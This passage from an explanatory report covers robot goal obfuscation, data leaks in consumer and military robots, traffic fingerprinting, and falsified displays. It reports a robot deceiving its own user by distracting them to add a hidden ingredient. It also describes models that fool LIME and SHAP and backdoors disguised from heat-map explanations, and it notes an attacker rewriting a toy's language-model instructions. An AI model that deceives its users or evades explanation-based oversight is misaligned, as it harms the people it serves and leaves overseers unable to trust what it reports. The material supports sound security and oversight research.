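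Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the adversary has no access to the robot's planning method. They suggest adding random noise to the planning. A stricter approach, which Chakraborti and colleagues attribute to separate work by Kulkarni and others, is to make plans secure, meaning that the observer sees the same thing whichever candidate goal is real. An adversary with a copy of the software could rerun it for every room and still not learn which one is the goal. In the hospital, every robot would visit both wings in the same order, with the same pauses.

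The table compares four policies, assuming that each room receives a third of the deliveries and that the thief knows the policy and makes the best possible guess.

| Policy | Average round trip | Thief names the right room |
|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 53 m | 67% |
| Both wings for Room 3 only | 73 m | 67% |
| Both wings for Room 3 and, at random, half of the others | 87 m | 50% |
| Always both wings | 100 m | 33% |

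The second policy adds 20 metres to the average trip and gives no protection against this thief. Random detours help, and the secure policy lowers the thief's success rate to that of someone who never looked, but it makes every delivery less efficient to keep the others secret. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) describes a military version of the same idea, in which reconnaissance drones flew over every road that could carry military traffic instead of only the one their operators cared about.

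### One plan for two observers

The nurse and the thief watch the same robot at the same time, whereas most earlier research had assumed that all observers were friendly or that all were hostile. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, planned for one of each. With n candidate goals, they score a plan by its goal difference:

goal difference = (goals possible for the adversary − goals possible for the friend) ÷ (n − 1)

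A score of 1 means the friend knows the goal and the adversary has ruled nothing out. For a delivery to Room 3, the direct route scores (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0 and the longer route scores (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1. A delivery to Room 1 can score at most (3 − 2) ÷ 2 = 0.5, because the nurse's tablet doesn't distinguish Room 1 from Room 2.

In the paper's example, two factories hold two packages each, and a truck collects two of the four. The friend can read barcodes that identify the factory, but the adversary can't, so the adversary can't rule out any of the six possible pairs. If the truck takes both packages from one factory, the friend knows the pair, and the score is 1. If it takes one from each factory, four pairs remain possible for the friend, and the score falls to (6 − 4) ÷ 5 = 0.4. The truck appears free to choose its packages, but a delivery robot usually has to take what someone ordered.

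The team tried two ways of finding good plans. Integer programming, which expresses the problem as equations and inequalities, finds the highest-scoring plan within a fixed number of steps. A faster search looks for any plan that meets preset limits, such as leaving at least two goals that seem possible to the adversary and at most two that seem possible to the friend.

Both methods, integer programming and search, were tested on 30 simulated problems in each of six domains. One domain was an 8 × 8 grid in which the adversary could tell only whether the robot had moved vertically or horizontally, while the friend could tell north or east from south or west. Others involved a can-collecting robot, stacks of blocks and delivery trucks. In the three simpler domains, integer programming scored highest, while search took less time and found shorter plans. An ordinary planner that ignored both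 observers was fastest but scored lowest.

Integer programming could not handle the three harder domains. The search averaged scores of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.36 on them, beating methods designed only to hide or only to show the goal. But these problems had five candidate goals, so a score of 0.25 means the adversary was left with just one more possible goal than the friend. Seven of the 90 harder problems also hit the 20-minute time limit. No people took part, so the results show what perfect reasoners could rule out, which may differ from what a nurse or a thief would conclude.

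### A thief who moves

All the work that Chakraborti and colleagues surveyed assumes a passive observer. They point out that a real observer might change position to see more, or interfere with the robot. The thief in the lobby could follow the robot into the west wing and watch it stop at Room 3. The extra 60 metres would then have delayed the thief only briefly.

The robot's planner also needs to know what each observer can see and already knows. A mistake about the nurse's tablet causes inconvenience, but one about the thief can expose the room. For example, if the thief has an accomplice in the east wing whom the planner doesn't know about, the planner would still count three possible rooms when the thief had only one left.

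Masters and Sardina assume that the observer is rational but naive, meaning she doesn't expect deception. They consider this reasonable for a first encounter, but expect someone who watched the robot repeatedly to adapt. A hospital robot makes the same trips every day, so an observer could watch it repeatedly. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024) criticise existing methods for assuming perfect knowledge of the setting and for requiring substantial new computation after a minor change. Later papers address some of these gaps, including *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) and *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026).

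### What if the friend and the thief stand in the same place?

Kulkarni and colleagues note that when both observers have the same sensors, there is no balance to strike between informing one and hiding the goal from the other. A nurse and a thief who see the same things and start with the same knowledge rule out the same rooms after every move. Every plan therefore has a goal difference of zero, and the robot's movements inform both of them or neither.

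The robot can still delay the moment when its goal becomes obvious. Masters and Sardina consider an observer who can see the whole route and bets on the destination towards which the robot has made the most progress. Let a be the shortest distance from the start to the real room, b the distance from the start to a decoy room, and c the distance between the two rooms. The closest the robot can get to the real room before the observer favours it is:

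(a + c − b) ÷ 2

If the robot's destination and a decoy room are both 40 metres from the start and 30 metres apart, the robot can keep an observer guessing until it is 15 metres from its destination. If the two rooms are only 4 metres apart, it can get within 2 metres. With several decoys, the smallest of these distances applies. This delay works best when the rooms are close together, but the nurse has to wait as long as the thief to find out where the robot is going.

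The robot needs a signal that only the nurse can interpret. Kulkarni and colleagues allow for this, because their "sensors" include background knowledge and earlier communication. For example, a blue light could mean Room 3 to the nurse but nothing to the thief. But a thief who followed the robot once would learn the code, so the hospital would have to change it for every delivery and send the new meaning to the nurse's tablet, when sending the room number would work just as well.

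Other people in the corridor mostly need to know the robot's next move, not its destination. If the robot takes the longer route, a turn signal in the lobby would show them which wing it is about to enter without ruling out any of the three rooms as its destination.

### Withholding and misleading

A robot can hide its goal by suggesting a false one, which Masters and Sardina call simulation ("showing the false"), or by keeping quiet, which they call dissimulation ("hiding the real"). *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023) uses the terms the same way and compares simulation to a lie and dissimulation to a lie of omission. Chakraborti and colleagues swap the two meanings in their discussion, although in their summary of concepts they correctly use "dissimulation" as another name for goal obfuscation.

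In path planning, simulation occurs when a false goal looks more likely than the real one. Dissimulation also covers steps at which the two look equally likely. Masters and Sardina compared the cost of both strategies on 50 problems set on maps from computer games, each with three extra candidate goals:

| Strategy | Average path cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | – |
| Best hiding path | 248.7 | 15% |
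| Decoy first, then the real goal | 375.2 | 74% |

Both strategies kept the model observer from identifying the real goal at every point tested before the final stretch, where no path can hide it. Going to the decoy first was therefore much less efficient without hiding the goal for longer. A human observer might also recognize the deception as soon as the robot passed the decoy without stopping. The two strategies can overlap, since the hiding path may include points where a decoy looks more likely than the real goal.

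Misleading an adversary can still help a robot. In an experiment by Shim and Arkin that Masters and Sardina describe, robots modelled on squirrels visited empty food stores when a competitor appeared to be watching. These robots kept their food significantly longer than robots that didn't deceive.

P7001 requires the information a robot gives to be honest, and whether hiding a goal meets that requirement depends on the method. A robot with no room number on its screen gives less information, but nothing false. Displaying "Room 1" on the way to Room 3 is dishonest, and so are the "pretend" actions in Kulkarni and colleagues' framework, which let a robot produce the signs of an action without performing it. Movement is harder to judge, partly because it isn't clear that a route counts as information under the standard. *Deceptive Robot Motion* (2015) uses "deception" for hiding information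 as well as for communicating false information, so calling a route deceptive doesn't establish that it communicates anything false.

A useful test, though not one taken from P7001, is whether the method would still work if everyone knew about it. If the hospital put up a notice saying that its robots visit both wings on every trip, the secure route would hide the room as well as before, and nobody would have reason to draw a false conclusion from it. A feint towards Room 1 works only while people believe the robot is going there. It also misleads people who pose no threat, such as a patient in Room 1 who gets out of bed to open the door.

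A robot may even deceive its own user. Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrated their methods with a Fetch robot in a cooking task. To hide an ingredient, the robot tried to distract the person beside it by asking them to stir, then added sugar from an unlabelled container. The person could tell that the robot had added something, but not whether it was sugar or salt. In the legible version, the robot asked the person to pass the labelled sugar. The researchers suggest that hiding ingredients could protect a secret recipe, but someone with diabetes would have good reason to object. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) note that the models of people's beliefs that help a machine explain itself can also help it deceive, and they doubt whether people want AI systems to tell even white lies.

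## What leaks through the software and networks behind the display?

In the hospital example, the nurse's tablet shows only which wing the robot delivered to, but the messages sent to the tablet may contain the robot's exact position. A thief who can read those messages can find out which room it went to without following it, even if the robot takes a 60-metre detour.

### From sensor to screen

Many robots run ROS 2, a free set of software tools that lets the programs in a robot exchange messages. A program publishes its messages under a named topic, and other programs subscribe to the topics they need. The path to the nurse's tablet might look like this:

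1. The lidar publishes distance readings, and the compartment lock publishes "open" or "closed".
2. Another program uses the lidar readings to work out where the robot is and publishes its position. The planner uses the position and publishes the next goal.
3. Middleware, the software layer that connects the programs, delivers each message to every subscriber. ROS 2 usually relies on a standard called DDS for this.
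4. A bridge program subscribes to the position and the lock, and forwards both to a hospital server or the manufacturer's cloud service.
5. The tablet fetches the latest values from the server and displays the wing.

Even if the screen no longer shows the room number, the robot's exact position still travels through the software and network behind it. ROS 2 offers encryption and access control, but developers have to switch them on. Without them, any computer on the robot's network can generally subscribe to a topic just as the planner does.

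Read access lets an attacker receive messages and learn the robot's state, while write access lets them send messages, which can give them control. A thief who can read the goal topic learns that the robot is going to Room 3, and one who can publish to it could send the robot to the loading bay. Read and write access often come together because one connection carries state in one direction and commands in the other, as the WiFi link on the University of Bath's R5 robot did.

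INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), a July advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes a control app with no login for the Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces and security teams. The display showed live camera video because operators need it to steer, but anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open the administration page and use it to watch the cameras, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop.

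Two other flaws affected the same app. An attacker with a modified copy of the app could join a session in progress and intercept the video without the operator noticing. Someone on the local network could disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. The advisory lists no fix for any of the three. Nine months earlier, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had listed three other flaws in the robot, one of them critical.

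### How many robots are exposed?

An attacker has to be near a Vision 60 to join its Wi-Fi, but some robots have been reachable from anywhere. DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018), in *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, searched the whole range of IPv4 addresses, the older and still common form of internet address, for robots running the first version of ROS. They found machines whose sensors and motors were open to anyone online. With permission from the researchers in charge of one robot at an American university, they viewed images from its camera and moved it.

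That scan is now mainly of historical interest. It looked for the ROS master, a central directory that ROS 2 does not use, and its results mostly cover research robots.

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a researcher known as tokay0 watched one regional Amazon cloud service for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers of Shark robot vacuums. About 674,000 gave a reply linked to a feature for receiving commands. The count measures how many robots depended on the service, not how many had been hacked.

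The same article reports on a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software, launched in December 2026. Of 255 records specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) described flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network with no login and no action by the user. Only 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix. However, these figures are a poor guide to the share of working robots that are exposed, because a record might concern ten robots or a million, and researchers choose which products to examine.

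### One key for a whole fleet

A home robot usually reports to its owner's phone through a broker, a server that passes messages between robots and apps. The broker should check which robots each account may read from or send commands to. If it doesn't, a key taken from one robot may work on all of them.

This happened with the Hookii Neomow, a robot lawnmower. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), a post by the security company IOActive, describes tests of the mower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. The testers used an AI agent, guided by people, that received only each product's name and access to the device. The agent found 38 flaws, 16 of them critical.

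Every mower held the same broker password. Starting from one mower, the agent reached the manufacturer's broker, which still had its default administrator login. The agent listed 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them. IOActive gives less detail about what the agent could read from each mower, so the case is better evidence that an attacker could control the robots than that their internal state leaked.

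An owner's app may need a mower's position and battery level, but displaying them doesn't require every mower to share one password. The exoskeleton also had weak access control, accepting 177 Bluetooth commands without a login, including commands to its motors, from up to 70 metres away. IOActive contacted all three manufacturers and reports no fixes. The exoskeleton's maker, Hypershell, replied that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports. IOActive sells security assessments and its partner, Alias Robotics, sells robot security products, so both have a commercial interest in such findings.

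Each Shark vacuum had its own digital certificate, but the certificates' permissions were far too broad. Tokay0 used the certificate from one vacuum he had bought to control another. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also get the live camera view, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. An owner's app might show the camera view and map, but there is little reason for it to fetch the password from the robot. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., SharkNinja fixed the permissions in its cloud service in July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything.

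DJI's Romo vacuum exposed more of the data that owners expect to see on their phones. Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to drive his own Romo with a PlayStation controller, extracted the token that identified him to DJI's servers. The token gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, Fortune (2026) reported. He could open live camera feeds, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes.

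According to Money.bg's *Как един потребител без да иска се превърна в "Големия брат*, the robots reported their battery levels, IP addresses and home maps every three seconds. An intruder with even ten seconds of access would therefore have received the maps. If the robots had sent a map only when the owner opened the app, most maps would not have crossed the network during those ten seconds. DJI admitted a fault in how it checked permissions and closed the largest security hole, though Azdoufal said serious ones remained.

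### What the Unitree G1 sent home

Poor access checks expose data to strangers, but a robot can also send data to its manufacturer without the owner knowing. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. In September 2025, they recorded ten minutes of its outgoing data, capturing the data before the robot encrypted it.

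The G1 sent a status report of about 4.5 KB to an outside server every 300 seconds without notifying its owner. The report included the robot's battery condition, its tilt, the torque and temperature of every joint, and which services were switched on, such as voice and perception. A technician could use most of this data on a dashboard to spot a failing motor.

The paper's evidence doesn't fully support calling the robot a "trojan horse" for surveillance. The G1 handled audio, video and lidar data internally and had software for streaming video to the cloud, but the researchers acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm that such recordings left the robot. They give a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the main connection. A 4.6 KB report every five minutes averages about 120 bits per second, less than one eight-thousandth of that rate, and the paper doesn't identify the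 rest of the traffic.

The evidence for local leaks is clearer. The G1 sent its audio, video and lidar data over DDS without encryption, so anyone on the same local network could receive them just by listening. Running commands on the robot required a separate flaw in its Bluetooth setup, which would execute a command hidden in a Wi-Fi name or password with full administrative rights. Every unit used the same encryption key to protect that setup, so the key offered no protection once somebody had extracted it.

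Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, later found two more ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, a version of the robot that Unitree lists as a separate model. One relied on a Unitree cloud service that gave out a robot's secret key without checking who owned the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree added the check in July 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., firmware released in September reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not verified this. Neither report mentions a change to the status reports or the unencrypted local data.

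### A toy that could not keep a secret

Azdoufal next examined Eilik and Eiliko, pocket-sized companion robots made by the Chinese company Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises The Verge's investigation of his findings. He could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the entire active fleet of 68,000 Eiliko robots, and their users' profiles, including those of more than 31,000 children.

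His own report gives lower figures of about 8.3 million conversations and between 61,500 and 68,000 robots active in the past year, according to Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*. Neither article explains the difference. The main finding doesn't depend on the exact totals, because The Verge also ran its own test. A reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes, during which the robot said, "Your secrets are safe with me." Within minutes, Azdoufal had the full transcript.

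The robot sends its owner's speech to servers in Beijing, which turn it into text, generate an answer with a language model and return the answer as synthetic speech. The service has to receive each question, but it doesn't have to keep the transcript indefinitely. Cybernews reports that the system analysed the conversations every night and built household profiles with 24 categories of information. TechSpot quotes a profile of a 52-year-old woman who "currently feels isolated", a detail that would be useful to a scammer.

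The company also kept some voice recordings. According to Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*, the company had promised in its privacy policy to delete them after processing.

Some of the cloud systems had no login checks, so Azdoufal had write access too. He could change the robot's memory, voice, language model and instructions. In one test, he made the reporter's robot insist that the Earth was flat. He controlled what the robot told its owner rather than where it moved. False output of this kind is part of the problem of falsified displays.

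Energize Lab did not respond substantively to The Verge's inquiries. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tehlikeli oyuncak! Dünyada tepki topladı, Türkiye'de satışta* reports that the company later apologised and said it had closed outside access, disabled the interface for changing the robots' answers remotely and suspended their long-term memory. Closing outside access protects the stored conversations from strangers, but the company may still have them.

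### What encrypted messages give away

Encryption would have stopped someone on the local network from watching the G1's video, but it doesn't hide when a robot sends a message or how long the message is. Tang, Barradas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic*, tested whether the timing and length of messages are enough to tell what a robot arm is doing.

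In one scenario, an operator in a hospital controls a robot arm in a patient's home, and an attacker taps the connection. The attacker can't break the encryption or get into either computer, but owns an identical arm and can record its traffic during known actions. A pattern of actions specific to one treatment could reveal the patient's illness.

The team at the University of Waterloo recorded a Kinova Gen3 arm with encrypted commands 50 times on each of four tasks: moving an object, pouring water, turning on a switch and pressing a key. Each recording lasted 5 to 30 seconds. Speeds, object positions and paths varied, so the attack could not rely on the arm repeating exactly the same movements.

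Each type of command left its own pattern. Moving the arm in a straight line usually produced a short exchange with a longer reply from the arm. Opening or closing the gripper took longer and produced a series of packets, each just over 100 bytes, in both directions. Moving an object requires the gripper to close and then open, so the recording contains two dense clusters of these packets. The arm only has to close its gripper before pressing a key.

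To find such patterns, the team used correlation, which measures how well a known pattern matches each part of a longer recording. Suppose a gripper command produces 3, 1 and 3 packets in successive tenths of a second, and the attacker records this sequence:

0, 0, 3, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0

The attacker slides the pattern along the recording, multiplies the overlapping numbers at each position and adds the results. The six positions give 9, 6, 19, 6, 9 and 0. The highest total, 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 19, marks the command. A real attack also has to allow for busy periods, which can produce high totals without matching the pattern. Once the attacker has located the commands, their order and spacing suggest the robot's action.

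The method identified the right action 97% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team ran ten rounds, each time training the method on nine-tenths of the recordings and testing it on the rest. Existing methods for recognising websites from encrypted traffic worked less well because they did not capture the detailed timing between commands.

The 97% applies to an attacker who knows that the arm is doing one of four things. A home robot does far more. Suppose it performs 1,000 actions, 10 of which are pouring water for a patient's medicine. If the attack recognises 97% of those but mistakes 3% of the other actions for pouring, it would flag about 10 real cases and 30 false ones, so only a quarter of its alarms would be correct. The arm and its controller also shared a wired connection, and delays on the public internet could blur the timing. But an attacker who watched for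 weeks could look for actions that recur at the same hour each day, so single mistakes would matter less.

Tang and colleagues considered two defences. Padding makes every packet the same length but leaves the timing visible. Sending fixed-size packets at a constant rate, with dummy packets when there is no command to send, hides both length and timing. For example, a controller that sends a 500-byte packet every 10 milliseconds uses 50,000 bytes per second even when the arm is idle. Sending one every 100 milliseconds cuts this to 5,000, but a command may then wait up to a tenth of a second, which could matter when the arm has to stop. The team concluded that balancing protection against network efficiency is difficult in practice.

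The University of Waterloo's *Robots are prone to privacy leaks despite encryption* also proposes changing the timing of the robot's programming interface or using software that reshapes the traffic as the robot works.

A dashboard's traffic could leak information in a similar way, though the experiment used commands and feedback instead. If the hospital robot sent an encrypted update whenever its compartment opened, an eavesdropper could count the deliveries and note their times. The G1's status reports would reveal much less this way, since they were nearly the same size and the robot sent them every five minutes whatever it was doing. A fixed schedule suits battery levels and joint temperatures, which change slowly, but not a warning that a person has to see at once.

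### Would the leaks exist without a display?

A critic could say that transparency causes none of these problems. Missing logins and shared passwords are ordinary security failures, found in many connected products that don't display their internal state. IOActive reports the same classes of flaw in robots that it found in 2017. Robots also collect data to navigate, answer questions and let manufacturers diagnose faults, and they would still collect it without a display.

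The objection is right about the cause of most of these leaks but weaker on how much data they exposed, because some of that data was there for people to look at. The table separates that data from the rest, based on what a display would need rather than on the companies' stated reasons.

| Exposed data | Would a display need it? |
|---|---|
| Vision 60: live video | Yes, for the operator to steer |
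| Romo: home map | Yes, for the owner's app, though the robot also needs a map to navigate |
| G1: joint temperatures | Only for a maintenance dashboard |
| Shark: Wi-Fi password | No, the robot needs it to connect |
| Eiliko: user profiles | No, they apparently supported the robot's memory |
| Eiliko: old voice recordings | No |

The data a display needs may exist even without the display. A Romo without an app would still build a map, but it could keep the map on board. The display adds a copy on a server and a way to request it, and DJI's faulty permission check then let a stranger make that request.

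The strongest case against the objection is a talking toy made by Bondu, which had a web portal where parents could see how their children were getting on with it. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, looked into the toy after a neighbour asked him whether it was safe (*Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, 2026). The portal accepted any Google account, according to PhoneArena's *Researchers find that a new children's AI toy might be putting them*, and exposed about 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations. A working login check would have prevented this, so it was an ordinary security failure. But the portal was itself the display, and without it strangers could not have read the transcripts this way.

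Removing displays would have done little to protect Eiliko's owners, because the service needed their speech to answer them. It would also have made the Vision 60 almost impossible to steer remotely. G1 owners had too little transparency, since they had no notice that the robot was sending data to an outside server every five minutes.

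## Can a state display be falsified, and can it expose an attack?

If the Unitree G1 had had a screen listing its outgoing connections, owners could have learned about the status reports. But Unitree would presumably have written the screen's software too, so owners would have had to trust the company to list everything. Similarly, a display can show a watchful person that something is wrong with a robot, but an intruder who controls the display can use it to reassure that person.

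### How a display can expose an attack

People can spot an attack when the display doesn't match what they know from another source. When Tencent Keen Security Lab hid a lane line from a Tesla, a driver could have noticed the line was missing from the car's screen but still on the road. A nurse who had sent a robot to Room 3 would know something was wrong if its screen showed "Loading bay".

An explanation can also help an operator decide what to check. If a saliency map highlights a small sticker on a lamp post when a delivery robot stops, the operator can cover the sticker and see whether the robot starts moving again.

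Roque and Damodaran (2022), in *Explainable AI for Security of Human-Interactive Robots*, proposed explanations for two groups. Operators, who use robots at home or at work, need to know how far to trust them, and the researchers built a working example for this purpose. Defenders, who protect robots from attackers, need to understand the attack itself. Roque and Damodaran describe attacks for this group in terms of control loops, the repeated cycles in which a machine senses, acts and senses the result. For example, a robot that veers off course may have received a false position or a false command, and each requires a different repair. The researchers then analysed how an incident response team could use such explanations.

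A working example and an analysis suggest that the idea is feasible, but they don't show how many attacks people would catch. There is also little evidence from experiments with passengers. *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions* describes one of the few such experiments, in which people using a simulated driverless taxi service experienced a normal ride, a passive attack and an active attack. It notes that little research has examined how such incidents affect trust and perceived safety.

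False alarms matter as much as detection rates. Suppose a warehouse robot has an amber warning light that comes on during 90% of days with tampering and 2% of days without. If 10 days in 1,000 involve tampering, the light will give 9 real warnings and about 20 false ones. If explanations such as "wheels slipping on wet floor" let staff dismiss 15 of the false warnings without missing a real one, 9 of the remaining 14 would be real. But a plausible explanation could also lead staff to dismiss a real warning.

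A display can be informative even when it stays dark. In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024), people watched videos of an approaching automated car and indicated when they would start to cross. The car's display could light up with the message "I am braking" or "I intend to yield to you". Whichever message the display was used to give, leaving it dark drew attention to the car's failure to yield. The study did not involve an attack, but a dark display could also warn people about a hacked car if the display still worked correctly.

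### How a display comes to be wrong

A display that works as designed can still be wrong, because it reports what the robot perceives, and the robot can be fooled. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 test in which researchers altered a speed limit sign and caused Tesla cars to speed up by 50 mph. If a car shows the false limit on its dashboard, an attentive driver can compare it with the sign. Removing the display would take away that check, although the displayed limit can also help an attacker refine the altered sign.

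In other attacks, the intruder alters the display's data or software so that the display no longer shows what the robot perceives. Azdoufal did something similar with speech when he made a reporter's Eiliko robot say that the Earth was flat. An intruder could also make a hospital tablet show a robot in the west wing while driving the robot to the loading bay. The nurse could discover this by looking for the robot, but not from the tablet.

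Attackers can also target the explanation method. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, repeatedly change parts of an input and use the changes in the model's output to estimate which parts mattered most. Many of these altered inputs look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that detected the altered inputs. The models discriminated by a sensitive attribute such as race on real records, but used a harmless attribute on altered ones. The explanations could then show the harmless attribute as the main reason.

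In that scenario, the attacker is whoever built the model. A delivery company could train its robots to avoid certain neighbourhoods and to give narrow pavements as the reason. An inspector could test this by requesting a delivery along a wide pavement in one of those neighbourhoods.

Later work showed that a heat map can hide a planted fault. In *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (2023), Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger trained image classifiers to give a wrong answer whenever a chosen mark appeared, while the heat map still looked normal. If a robot's vision model had such a fault, the operator might see nothing unusual in the heat map when the robot misread a marked object. Both studies used software models, so they show that the manipulation is possible but not how well it would work on a moving robot.

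### Pedestrians who meet a false signal

Several experiments have tested what people do when a car's external display is wrong. They simulate malfunctions rather than attacks, but a pedestrian would see the same thing in either case.

In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) put 18 participants in virtual reality beside a road with a banknote in the middle. An automated car approached at 30 km/h and showed either a green figure, meaning it would stop, or a yellow hand, meaning it would not. Each participant met the car 12 times. For nine of the participants, the display was wrong on the ninth encounter. The error alternated between a green figure on a car that kept going and a yellow hand on a car that stopped.

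People followed the display in all 207 encounters in which it was correct. In the nine in which it was wrong, everyone waited. Those who saw the yellow hand obeyed a false signal and stood in front of a stationary car. Those who saw the green figure did not follow it, but only four or five people encountered this more dangerous error, too few to show that pedestrians are safe from it.

Trust in the display started high, rose slightly, fell sharply at the error and recovered on the next encounter. Only two of the nine people who had seen a false signal later said the car had not behaved as expected, and nobody told the experimenter that it had made a mistake. If people on a real street respond the same way, a manufacturer can't rely on them to report a hacked display.

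*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger test in a room with a street projected around the participants. A car approached at 30 mph with a bright, pulsing band of light that came on when it was going to yield. The researchers told participants that the car was yielding if the band was lit, and might or might not yield if it was unlit. For one group the light came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the other a second after.

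The light was reliable for 36 encounters. On the 37th it came on, but the car kept going. After 12 more reliable encounters, the same thing happened. The table shows how many people were on the road when the car passed.

| | Early light (28 people) | Late light (25 people) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First false signal | 10 | 9 | 19 (36%) |
| Second false signal | 0 | 5 | 5 (9%) |

By comparison, during the 12 earlier encounters when the car did not yield and the light was off, only four of the 53 people had been on the road in front of it as it passed. The false light therefore seems to have drawn people onto the road. Many had stopped at the edge and started walking as soon as the light came on, although they could see that the car wasn't slowing down. Some stepped back in time.

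This doesn't necessarily contradict the smaller experiment. If each person who saw a false green figure had a 36% chance of stepping out, there would still be an 11% to 17% chance that none of four or five people did so.

Trust fell to about 2 out of 10 at each false signal. It mostly recovered right after the first false signal, but the early-light group still trusted the car less than before and entered the road later. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* suggests that this group had learned to check whether the car was slowing, while the late-light group had less time to check. That explanation is speculative, since the researchers had expected the early light to cause more misuse.

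The percentages may not carry over to a real street. The researchers made the light brighter because people in pilot tests sometimes overlooked it, and they left out seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't yielding. The cars couldn't hurt anyone, either. Still, the results suggest that a false signal can be more dangerous when the display has been right before, and that one bad experience doesn't protect everyone.

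### True signals that mislead

An attacker may not have to falsify a signal if people misunderstand a true one. *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) tested a car that signalled whenever it braked. In 24 of every 30 encounters it was yielding to the pedestrian, and in the other six it was slowing for a red light further on. The signal was either flashing headlights, which British drivers commonly use to give way, or an unfamiliar pulsing light band. The researchers didn't explain either signal.

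When the car was slowing for the red light, the overall crossing rate was much the same with and without a signal. But while the car was between 6 and 39 metres away, when it was hardest to judge what it would do, people began crossing in 17% of encounters with flashing headlights, 7% with the light band and 11% with no signal. The headlights also led to more collisions than the light band. An attacker might therefore get more people to step out by imitating a familiar signal than by inventing one. But Lee and colleagues also found that people became more cautious and relied less on the signal alone as the experiment went on.

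Signals can also reach people they were not meant for. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (eHMIs are external displays), Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 45 people on a virtual four-lane road. A signal from a yielding car in one lane could mislead people about a car in another. Signs that told the pedestrian what to do, such as "Walk", caused more of these errors than signs that described what the car was doing, such as "Braking". Someone could create this danger by making the car in one lane stop, without hacking anything. Most participants studied or worked in transport, so other pedestrians may respond differently.

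Describing the car's state doesn't remove the problem. In the video experiment, people repeatedly took "I am braking" to mean that the car would yield.

### Why the display is not independent evidence

In the warehouse example, the intruder could not control the amber light. The light stays off on about 971 of the 1,000 days, and tampering occurs on only one of those, so seeing it off lowers the chance of tampering from 1% to about 0.1%.

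Now suppose that the intruder controls the computer that switches on the light, and keeps it off. It is off on all 10 days of tampering and on about 970 ordinary days. The chance of tampering on a day when the light is off is 10 in 980, or about 1%, which is what staff would have estimated without looking. In general:

odds of tampering after looking = odds before looking × P(light off | tampering) ÷ P(light off | no tampering)

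If the intruder has not tampered with the light, the last two terms are 0.10 ÷ 0.98, so the odds fall to about a tenth of their earlier value. If the intruder controls the light, the terms are 1 ÷ 0.98 and the odds barely change, because a display fed by a compromised computer is not independent evidence of that computer's state.

Joint temperatures, a planned route and a reasoning trace may look more convincing than a single light, but an intruder who controls the robot's computer can falsify all of them. A warning is more credible than a display that reports normal operation, because an intruder who wants to stay hidden has no reason to fake a warning. The warning could still be false, since an intruder may want staff to switch the robot off.

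The argument is weaker when intruders control only part of the system. If half of them could keep the amber light off, an unlit light would still lower the chance of tampering to about 0.6%. A false display also has to match what people can see for themselves. A nurse standing beside the robot would notice if it turned left while its screen showed a route to the right. A remote operator can't make that comparison if the video comes through the same compromised computer.

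But people don't always use the independent evidence they have. Everyone in the experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues could see the car's speed, and about a third still walked in front of it.

### What separate checks can add

A separate sensor helps expose a falsified display if an intruder can't alter the sensor's readings through the robot's computer. For example, a hospital could fit each room with a reader that detects the robot at the door and reports to the nurse's tablet over another network. If an intruder had a 1 in 100 chance of compromising the robot and the same chance of compromising the reader, and the two were independent, the chance of compromising both would be 1 in 10,000. If the two systems shared a password, that chance could rise to nearly 1 in 100.

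Extra sensors that report through the robot's own computer offer less protection, since an intruder on that computer can replace all the readings. They can still reveal that one sensor has been fooled, for example when the camera misses an object that the lidar detects. But comparing sensors also causes more false alarms. If two yes-or-no sensors are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, they will disagree about 2% of the time without any attack.

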